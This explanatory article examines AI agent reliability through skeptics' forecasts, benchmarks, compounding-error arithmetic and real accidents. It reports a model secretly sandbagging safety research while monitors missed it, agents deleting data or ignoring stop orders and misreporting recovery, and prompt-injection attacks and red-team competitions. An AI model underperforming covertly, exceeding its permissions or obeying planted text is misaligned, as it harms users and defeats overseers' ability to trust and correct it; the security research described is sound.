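# Skeptics of AI agent reliability and whether agents are capable enough to be dangerous

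## What did Gary Marcus and other skeptics say about the "year of agents"?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text based on patterns in its training data. A chatbot shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent's software treats some of the text as commands, runs them, feeds the results back to the model and repeats. In *2025*, his review of the year, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defined an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Because an agent acts on the model's text, a mistake can have worse consequences. An agent that gets a hotel's cancellation policy wrong may book the user a non-refundable room, whereas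 a chatbot would only give the user a wrong answer.

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does what it should, and how limited the damage is when it fails. An agent that books the right flight seven times out of ten is capable of booking flights, but few people would give it their credit card. A company can demonstrate capability with one good run, but customers need reliability if they want to hand over a task and stop watching.

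Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has written six books on natural and artificial intelligence and founded a machine-learning company that Uber bought. He has long argued, most directly in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025), that more data and computing power will not by themselves turn today's models into general intelligence. He has doubts about agents but still worries about them, and in October 2026 he called for a recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026).

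### What the companies promised

At the start of 2025, the heads of the leading AI companies set high expectations for agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *Reflections* that the year "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times that 2025 would be the year when AI could do what a PhD student or early-career professional can do. That August, Marcus (2025) quoted the remark in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called agents "the new digital workforce" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, predicted a multitrillion-dollar industry.

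These statements were less definite than the headlines they produced. Altman wrote "may" and spoke only of the first agents. Amodei's comparison was about AI's capabilities, and he also gave a slower timetable that January. The Decoder quoted him as relatively confident that models would gradually become better than people at almost everything over two or three years. Altman's forecast required more reliability, because agents hardly change a company's output if employees have to redo the agents' work.

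On 1 January, Marcus (2025) predicted in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that agents would be "endlessly hyped throughout 2025 but far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. He listed this among his high-confidence predictions. Two weeks later, when OpenAI released Tasks, a modest feature for scheduling reminders and summaries, Marcus (2025) gave a longer timetable. He predicted that people would eventually have their own agents, that companies would have armies of them, and that they would be worth trillions. But he said this would not happen in 2025, 2026 or 2027, and probably not before the end of the decade outside narrow uses.

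Marcus had this worry before the agent products came out. At Christmas 2022, in forecasts about the coming GPT-4, he predicted that nobody would be able to simply connect a model's output to a database or a virtual assistant and get predictable results. An agent is more or less that kind of connection. He revisited these forecasts in *ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*.

### The August 2025 essay

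Marcus granted that by August the large companies had all introduced agents, but he knew of none that were reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Google's Project Astra was open only to testers on a waiting list. OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent, which operates its own virtual computer, but warned that it could still make mistakes and that its direct access to users' data brought new risks.

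Marcus's evidence was of mixed quality. Some of it was testimony from a Fortune story in which customers of agent companies complained that reality did not match the hype, a Reddit critique by someone in the industry, and a usually optimistic commentator on X who could not find a use for ChatGPT agent. This testimony shows that some people were disappointed, but not how common disappointment was. On coding agents, Marcus cited Armando Solar-Lezama, an MIT professor who compared AI to a new credit card for running up technical debt, the future work that programmers create when they accept hasty code.

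Two of his items were systematic tests. The company Penrose had models keep track of account balances over a year of real business data and found that their errors compounded over time. A Carnegie Mellon benchmark of simulated office work showed failure rates of 70% on some tasks. Marcus acknowledged that Penrose had run its test before ChatGPT agent came out, though he doubted that the newer product would do much better. A failure rate of 70% also leaves open whether an agent never manages a given task or manages it now and then, and the remedy would differ. (Marcus cited security tests as well, in which attackers got the better of every agent at least occasionally.)

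Marcus argues that these failures occur because a language model mimics the kinds of words people use when they carry out a task, often aptly, but lacks what he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2019 called deep understanding. It has no concept of what it means to delete a database or invent a calendar entry. Whether an agent makes such a mistake therefore depends mostly on which pattern it happens to reproduce, and it may fail today at a task it got right yesterday. The problem is worse for agents because their tasks have many steps, each of which is another chance for error, so they eventually fail.

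Marcus therefore thinks a larger model of the same kind will not solve the problem. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, symbols and models of the world. A world model in this sense represents what things exist, how they relate and what an action would do to them. An agent built this way might store the explicit fact that a database contains the only copy of a firm's customer records, and a rule could then stop the agent from deleting it, whatever text the neural network produced.

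Some parts of this argument could be right even if others are wrong. The point about many steps applies to any worker with an appreciable error rate, human or machine, whether or not the worker understands the task. Its force depends on how often a step goes wrong and whether the worker notices and repairs the mistake. The claim that missing understanding causes the errors is much harder to test. Agents could become far more reliable without settling the question, because Marcus could attribute the improvement to better mimicry and his opponents could attribute it to the beginnings of understanding. His doubt that language models will "ever" provide the right foundation is a strong forecast about research.

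In the same essay, Marcus wrote that he did not expect agents to go away, and that they would eventually be among the biggest time-savers in history. He complained that investors had put close to a trillion dollars into one approach and, he guessed, 1% of that into the alternatives.

### Karpathy and Newport

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, reached a similar conclusion about 2025 from quite different premises. In October of that year he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the industry was over-predicting and that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He was thinking of an agent as something like an employee or an intern, and he said nobody would hire one yet because "they just don't work." He said agents were not intelligent enough, could not use a computer well, and could not learn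 continually, so a person could not tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

Willison (2025) pointed out that this is a much higher standard than tools in a loop. That difference explains how Karpathy could say in the same conversation that agents did not work and that he used Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive.

Like Marcus, Karpathy described training as imitation of what people have put on the internet, and said that agents are poor at going beyond that material. But he thought the remaining problems could be solved in about ten years, an estimate based on intuition from some fifteen years in the field. He also considered language models the necessary foundation for agents, while Marcus doubts that reliable agents can be built on them at all. Karpathy had worked on an early OpenAI project to build agents that used a keyboard and mouse on web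 pages, and in hindsight he judged that it failed because there was not yet a language model to build on.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes for the New Yorker, was more interested in how people had come to believe the forecasts. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, published in January 2026, he recalled that OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, had promised that ChatGPT would fill out paperwork and book hotel rooms, and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce had announced a "digital labor revolution". In one of Newport's examples, an agent instead spent fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a real-estate website. Marcus told him that the companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Newport concluded that people should stop reacting to what AI might do and respond to what it does now, a rule that applies to confident forecasts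 of failure as well as success.

### The exception for coding

Newport made a large exception for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which he said had become very good at programming problems with many steps. He thought the industry had wrongly assumed that this skill would carry over to other work. He placed the success of coding agents in earlier years, but according to Willison's chronology, Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex that May, so the success came in the same year that Marcus and Newport were assessing.

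Willison had also been a skeptic. At the start of 2025 he predicted that agents would not happen, partly because text can easily mislead the models that read it. At the end of the year he called himself "half right". No assistant that could do anything had appeared, he said, but agents for coding and search had proved extraordinarily useful. Anthropic said Claude Code's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by early December.

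Revenue shows that people will pay for a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool can work unsupervised. Willison's account partly supports Marcus on reliability up to autumn 2025. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, Willison (2026) wrote that Claude Code had not felt reliable enough to be his daily tool until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, because he had to correct it too often. In a September talk published as *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, Willison (2026) said that with Opus 4.5, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in Codex, coding agents went from making frequent mistakes to being dependable enough for everyday use. Karpathy changed his mind at about the same time. Coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, and The Decoder reported his view that they had crossed a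 threshold of coherence. These are two expert programmers' impressions rather than measurements, but they agree on the date, and both men had earlier said the opposite.

The "dud" verdict was defensible for coding agents in August 2025 but out of date by the end of the year. For general assistants that book travel and manage calendars, it held for all of 2025. The difference is probably due in part to how easily the work can be checked. A coding agent can run what it has written, read the error message and try again, and developers can train models on problems where a computer checks the answer. An agent booking a hotel has no comparable way to test its work before spending the money.

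Marcus came to think highly of Claude Code, though not of language models. The title of his April 2026 piece, *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, referred to Claude Code, which he counted as a vindication. Leaked source code had revealed that a 3,167-line component at the centre of the product was largely a conventional set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He argued that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

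The timing does not fit that explanation well. Claude Code had been on sale for nine months when Willison began to trust it, and he says the change was in the model. Codex, a different company's product, improved in the same month, also with a new model. The rules may well be necessary, and Anthropic may have improved them, but they do not obviously account for the sudden improvement. Marcus also counted any system that calls code as partly symbolic. By that standard, ChatGPT agent, which runs commands in a terminal, was neurosymbolic when he dismissed it in August. He can fairly reply that he had asked for much more, including rich world models, and that he still called Claude Code far from perfect.

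### How Marcus scored himself

At the end of 2025, Marcus counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions as correct, including the one about agents. He did not say which one was wrong.

Some of the seventeen predictions could have been clearly proved wrong. Marcus had predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he had set for a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce, and that it would replace few if any radiologists. The workforce prediction was a safe one, since hardly anyone expected AI to replace that many workers within twelve months. His prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive is harder to check because it depends on who defines the term. When an essay in Nature claimed that it had already arrived, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s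 arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that supporters of the claim were confusing benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

Other predictions were almost certain to come true. Marcus predicted that unreliability, hallucinations (fluent false statements) and "reasoning flubs" would each "continue to haunt" generative AI. He didn't specify how often these problems had to occur, so a handful of embarrassing examples would satisfy all three predictions. The three are also close to being the same prediction, and the forecast about agents nearly repeats it. A score of sixteen out of seventeen therefore overstates how many separate things he got right.

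Marcus's forecast about agents set no threshold for "far from reliable" and made an exception for narrow uses. Whether it held through the last weeks of the year depends on whether coding counts as narrow. If it does, Marcus was right, but his exception covers the most important agent product of 2025. If software development is too broad to count, he was right only until about November. His forecast still compares well with the promises made that January, since Amodei and Altman offered no test either, and ordinary users did not get the general-purpose digital colleague they had been led to expect.

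In his predictions for 2026, Marcus again said that artificial general intelligence would not arrive that year or the next. He said household robots would be "all demo and very little product", which can be checked against sales figures. He predicted that AI would become an issue in the American midterm elections for the first time, which can be checked if "issue" is defined first. He also said that work on world models and neurosymbolic AI would "escalate", but almost any increase would satisfy that prediction. He expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of an investment bubble but allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, so a rise in 2026 would not prove him wrong. He expected his predictions to do less well than the previous year's because the field had become more open to new ideas.

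In January 2025, he predicted that agents would not do a large share of the world's knowledge work in any of the following three years. Of his forecasts, this is the most at risk of being proved wrong, because it covers a fixed period and progress has not slowed since he made it. Willison counts the November 2025 models as the first of three jumps in coding agents' abilities within twelve months.

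## How reliable are AI agents, and how fast is that changing?

Marcus argues that agents fail at tasks with many steps, and Willison reports that coding agents became dependable in late 2025. Both claims are about error rates. On a long task, a small change in how often an agent makes mistakes, or in how many of them it corrects, can determine whether the agent is useful.

### Compounding error

An agent becomes less likely to finish a task as the number of steps that can go wrong grows, an effect called compounding error. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of finishing is p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will therefore finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. An agent that gets 99.9% right will finish about 90% of the time, though someone watching only a few steps would struggle to tell the two apart.

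This calculation assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake, but coding agents often do. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step catches and fixes 80% of its mistakes, 0.2% of its steps leave a lasting error, and it finishes the same task about 82% of the time.

| Agent | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per step, no repairs | 90% | 37% | under 1% |
| 99% per step, repairs 80% of slips | 98% | 82% | 37% |
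| 99.9% per step, no repairs | 99% | 90% | 61% |

Error recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy. But an agent can only recover from a mistake it notices, and it cannot take back a payment or restore a file that has no backup, which is how some real-world accidents happen.

The assumption of independent failures is also doubtful, because agents are much better at some tasks than others. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right on half its tasks and 98.1% on the other half still averages 99%, but it finishes about 53% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula predicts. About 90% of its failures fall in the harder half, so a user who knows which tasks are harder can avoid most of them. The formula explains why long tasks are harder, but it gives poor forecasts unless someone has measured how often the agent repairs its errors and which tasks they cluster in.

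### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

A customer can't tell from an agent's average success rate whether a request that worked today will work tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability separately from average success. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve metrics. The six Princeton researchers first circulated the paper in February 2026, and the later conference version covers models released up to the middle of that year.

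Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. The researchers ran every task five times and scored the outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times or fails all five times. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Other consistency metrics compare the runs by the types of action the agent took, the order of those actions, and the time and money it used.

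Robustness is the agent's ability to cope with changes that should make no difference. The researchers reworded each instruction five ways, changed the names and formats in the agent's tools, and made tools fail 20% of the time. They divided the agent's accuracy under each kind of change by its normal accuracy.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked the agent after each task how confident it was. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks to which it gives 80% confidence. An agent with good discrimination gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user can't tell which results to check.

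The paper defines safety narrowly, as how often the agent breaks a rule, such as one against changing a booking without authorisation, multiplied by how serious the breaches are. A language model judged the breaches. The researchers left safety out of the overall score, which averages the other three dimensions, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest.

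Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Calibration and rule-following improved noticeably, while consistency and discrimination hardly changed. Most models handled broken tools well, but many still had trouble when a user phrased the same request differently. The most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

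The weak result on discrimination matters for error recovery because an agent that can't tell its failures from its successes is unlikely to catch 80% of its errors without an outside check, such as a program crashing.

Part of the lag may come from how the researchers defined consistency. When a model that never solved a hard problem starts solving it four times out of five, its consistency on that problem falls from 1 to 0.36, although its user is better off. The researchers had a good reason to separate reliability from capability, since of two equally accurate agents, the one that always fails at the same known tasks is easier to work with. But agents could have become more dependable at the tasks they could already do even if the overall score stayed flat. The researchers also ran the models in one simple tool loop per benchmark. They have yet to test Claude Code and Codex, the products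 that changed Willison's and Karpathy's minds.

### Success rates on paid work

Agents have improved quickly on benchmarks built from office and freelance work, which measure whether the finished product is good enough. TheAgentCompany, the Carnegie Mellon benchmark that Marcus cited in August 2025, is now mostly of historical interest. *ShellBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark of everyday tasks, describes it as a simulated software company with 175 tasks and weighted checkpoints, which give an agent credit for completing part of a job. The 70% failure rate that Marcus cited on some tasks came from agents that are now several generations old.

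The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on about 250 real freelance projects of the kind posted on Upwork, each of which would take a professional hours or days. Human experts judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In April 2026, MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) still reported that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

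That is a sixteenfold rise in thirteen months. A client who hired Fable 5.2 for these projects would still get substandard work on most of them. The index also doesn't measure whether the agent would succeed again on a project it had completed once.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, built a broader test called *Agents' Last Exam*. They collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields from more than 250 professionals, who submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Scripts check most of the results against a reference solution. The group published only about a tenth of the tasks, to keep developers from training on the answers, and ran the agents on that public set.

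In the June 2026 paper, the best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 24.0% of the tasks. (*AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (PYMNTS, July 2026) gave 26.2%.) Codex passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, where its average score with partial credit was 64.7%, so it often got most of a job right without finishing it. It passed none of the hardest tier, where the average across agents was below 1%. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an older set of command-line tasks.

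Sun and colleagues also examined the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. About three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialised knowledge. For example, the agent would write an improvised script where a professional would use the proper design software. This suggests that compounding error doesn't fully explain why agents fail, because an agent with the wrong plan will fail however accurately it carries out each step.

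Scores have risen since June. An undated leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page shows Claude Opus 5.5 passing 38.2% of 147 tasks and GPT-6 Astra passing 34.2%. The *Agents' Last Exam* page on LLM Reference, a tracking site, lists a Google DeepMind result of 75.8% from November, but this is an average score with partial credit on a revised set of 122 tasks. The closest comparison is Opus 5.5's average score of 63.2%, though that came from a different set of tasks.

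Employers may expect more of an agent than a benchmark requires. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task can be before agents start to fail at it. It pays experienced professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon as the length at which it is 80%. A two-hour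 horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

An agent's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so a customer who wants fewer failures has to stick to shorter tasks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Its 50% horizon was thus about 5.5 times as long as its 80% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the method, found a ratio of roughly five across models.

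If agents had a constant, independent chance of a fatal error in each minute of work, as the simple compounding formula assumes, the ratio would be only about 3.1. The actual ratio is larger, which suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. METR's data on GPT-5 also suggest this. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

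METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough estimate, extending GPT-5's curve to 99% suggests that an agent with a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a programmer two hours might be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

These horizons have grown quickly. The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the 80% horizon followed a similar trend. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.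 METR (2026) had already noted in January that its test suite contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do.

Together, the two trends give a rough estimate of how long agents will take to become more reliable. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both grow at the same rate, newer agents will complete 80% of the time a task that today's agents complete half the time after about 16 months at the slower doubling rate, or nine months at the faster one. Reaching 99% on the same task would take nearly three years even at the faster rate, if the curve holds that far out.

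This also helps to reconcile METR's results with those of Rabanser and colleagues. As agents become more capable, they become more reliable at any given task, but they remain about as erratic as before on tasks at the limit of their ability. Users keep seeing this erratic behavior because people keep giving agents harder work.

Statisticians and critics have questioned what the horizons measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking a person between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-5's 80% horizon was within that 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight improvement can change the horizon greatly. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness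 check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the estimated speed of progress is more reliable than any particular horizon.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Agents did worse on messier tasks in the original study, where no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half (Transformer, *Against the METR graph*). METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of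 the results useful. Yet on tasks with checkable answers, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model. The exception for coding that Newport and Willison noticed in 2025 has become a general pattern, with agents improving fastest on work that a computer can check.

### Is unreliability built into language models?

Some researchers argue that no amount of progress will make language models reliable. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue this from computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, and some problems need more. Sikka and Sikka conclude that beyond a certain complexity, language models can neither carry out a task nor verify that someone else has done it correctly.

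The limit matters less for an agent than for a model working alone, because an agent can write and run a program for a calculation the model can't do itself, then use other software to test the answer. Many of the tasks that agents get wrong, such as choosing a value from a drop-down menu, need very little computation, so a limit on very complex problems can't explain those failures.

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) had also argued that false output is an innate limitation, but it acknowledges that its proof does not cover errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Arguments of this type often show that for any model there is some question it will get wrong, but not how often such questions come up. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that some errors are unavoidable and argues that they can become rare enough not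 to matter in practice. The frequency of errors matters for agents because even small error rates add up over many steps. Over 100 steps, an agent with a 1% error rate per step usually fails, while one with a 0.1% rate usually succeeds.

Sikka and Sikka's result concerns problems above a complexity threshold, so progress since July 2025 doesn't disprove it, but that progress indicates that the threshold was not what held agents back. Agents built on language models went from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which would have been impossible if those projects had been beyond them in principle. Marcus's explanation, that models lack understanding, is a separate claim that the complexity argument doesn't support.

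### Failures that are not inability

All these benchmarks treat a failed task as one the agent could not do on that attempt. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes an exception. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when OpenAI described it as safety research. The model didn't tell its users that it was doing worse work.

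An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the later model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, but did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

The finding covers one model and one kind of work, so it gives little reason to think that agents are deliberately failing at freelance projects. But it does make a low score weaker evidence that an agent lacks ability. A user who sees only a poor result can't tell whether the agent was unable to do the work, had an unlucky run, or held back.

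## How do unreliable agents cause accidents?

An accident is harm that neither the agent's user nor its developer intended. Even an agent that makes constant mistakes is harmless if it can't do anything that matters, so accidents depend on which accounts, data, systems and permissions the agent can use. Marcus made this argument in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* in March 2023, when few companies were selling agents. He used the term "MAI risk", for mediocre AI, to describe the danger from AI that is unreliable but has many users and access to the world.

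Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just begun to worry publicly about losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus did not expect such machines soon, and he still thought language models had little to do with superintelligence. But he argued that danger depends less on intelligence than on power, which often comes down to access. He gave the extreme example of "a single idiot with the nuclear codes". He also pointed to Adept, a start-up that had raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, although the models still made things up. Much of the essay is about criminals deliberately misusing AI, but the point about access also applies to a law-abiding user's agent.

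Raji, Kumar and colleagues had made a related argument in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), though not about agents or superintelligence. They argued that debates about AI ethics tended to assume deployed systems worked, when many did not, and that the failures themselves hurt people.

Access and intelligence are harder to separate than the nuclear example suggests. People give access to agents that seem to work, and a skilled agent can sometimes gain access that nobody gave it. The agents most likely to cause accidents are therefore the ones that work well enough for users to stop checking them, but still make mistakes often enough to do damage.

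### Why better reliability can mean more accidents

The number of accidents depends on how often agents act as well as how often they go wrong. If agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 destroys something, they make ten destructive errors a day. If they become ten times as reliable but people use them twenty times as much, the number rises to twenty. These figures are invented, but errors increase with any technology whose use grows faster than its error rate falls.

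| Situation | Actions a day | Destructive errors | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Ten times as reliable, same use | 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |
| Ten times as reliable, twenty times the use | 20 million | 1 in 1 million | 20 |
| The same, with safeguards that stop 90% of errors | 20 million | 1 in 1 million | 2 |

Each action in the third row is still ten times safer than at the start, so adopting agents can make sense for individuals even while total accidents rise. People who never chose to use an agent, such as the customers whose records it handles, are exposed to the extra accidents without getting the convenience. The damage per error can also grow, because users who trust an agent more tend to connect it to more important things.

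Errors this rare are hard to find before a product goes on sale. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would have to watch about 300,000 representative actions without seeing a destructive error. A benchmark of a few hundred tasks can show that an agent usually does its job, but may miss the error that deletes a customer's files.

### Blunders

Agents can cause accidents even when no one is attacking them. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account, he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. It then deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin restored the data himself. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the agent's development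 databases from live ones.

Lemkin's instruction was only text for the model to process. The agent still had permission to delete the database, so nothing stopped it when it failed to follow the instruction. With separate test and production databases, the same mistake would destroy only a test copy.

An agent indirectly caused an accident at Meta in March 2026. Landymore reported in *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* that an engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to view. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

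Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. It blamed human error, because the agent had only answered a question and the employee knew that the answer came from a bot. That fairly describes the last step, but the agent had also published advice that no one had approved. The person who might have caught the error acted on it instead, and a human check does little good if the human assumes that the agent is right.

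Landymore also reports that Amazon's in-house coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025, in one case by deleting an entire coding environment. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her personal computer. It nearly wiped out her email inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Like Lemkin, Yue was relying on the agent to obey a message when she needed a control outside the agent to stop it.

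### Manipulation

In other accidents, an outsider steers the agent, usually through prompt injection. The attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the text as if its user had written it. The attacker intends the harm, but the user and the developer don't.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one long document, and *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that there is no rigorous way to keep the two apart. A developer can label a web page "for information only", but the model may still follow a command on the page. An agent that reads email, public web pages or other people's code may therefore follow instructions written by strangers.

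In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare* (August 2025), Marcus and the security researcher Nathan Hamiel described a talk in which two Nvidia researchers hid instructions in code and documentation where a programmer would be unlikely to notice them but a coding agent would read them. If the user has allowed the agent to run commands without asking, an attacker might take over the computer. Requiring confirmation helps, but a hurried programmer facing a long series of changes may approve a bad one without reading it.

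Hamiel and his colleague Nils Amiet also broke into CodeRabbit, a popular AI tool that reviews code. They gained read and write access to the code in more than a million repositories, then told the company, which fixed the flaw. This is the most alarming demonstration in the essay, but they did it by exploiting a conventional program that CodeRabbit ran with very broad permissions, not by fooling a language model. The attack is better evidence for Marcus's point about access than for his point about models that don't understand what they read.

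The security company Gray Swan used a public competition in March and April 2025 to measure how often attacks on AI agents succeed. The UK AI Security Institute was the competition's main sponsor. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. All the tools and data were simulated. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed many times. Gray Swan (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode had the lowest failure rate, breaking its rules in 1.47% of chats, and that Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, at 6.49%.

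The 1.47% comes from a competition in which everyone was attacking the agent for a cash prize, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions go wrong. It is high for a determined attacker, who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1.47% chance of success, the attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 47 attempts and about a 95% chance in 200. A lower rate would still be enough for an attacker who can send thousands of emails to thousands of agents.

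*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025), which analysed the competition, found that attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. It also found little connection between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to fool. If that pattern continues, agents could become much better at their work without becoming much safer to expose to strangers.

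Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. NIST, the US standards agency, described a later Gray Swan competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and found at least one successful attack on each. There may have been some progress. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which draws on a Gray Swan competition with 41 target behaviours, reports that some models had no successful attacks for some behaviours, whereas in 2025 every model had failed on every behaviour tested. The later competition had fewer attackers and different tasks, so the two results are hard to compare.

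### The incidents of autumn 2026

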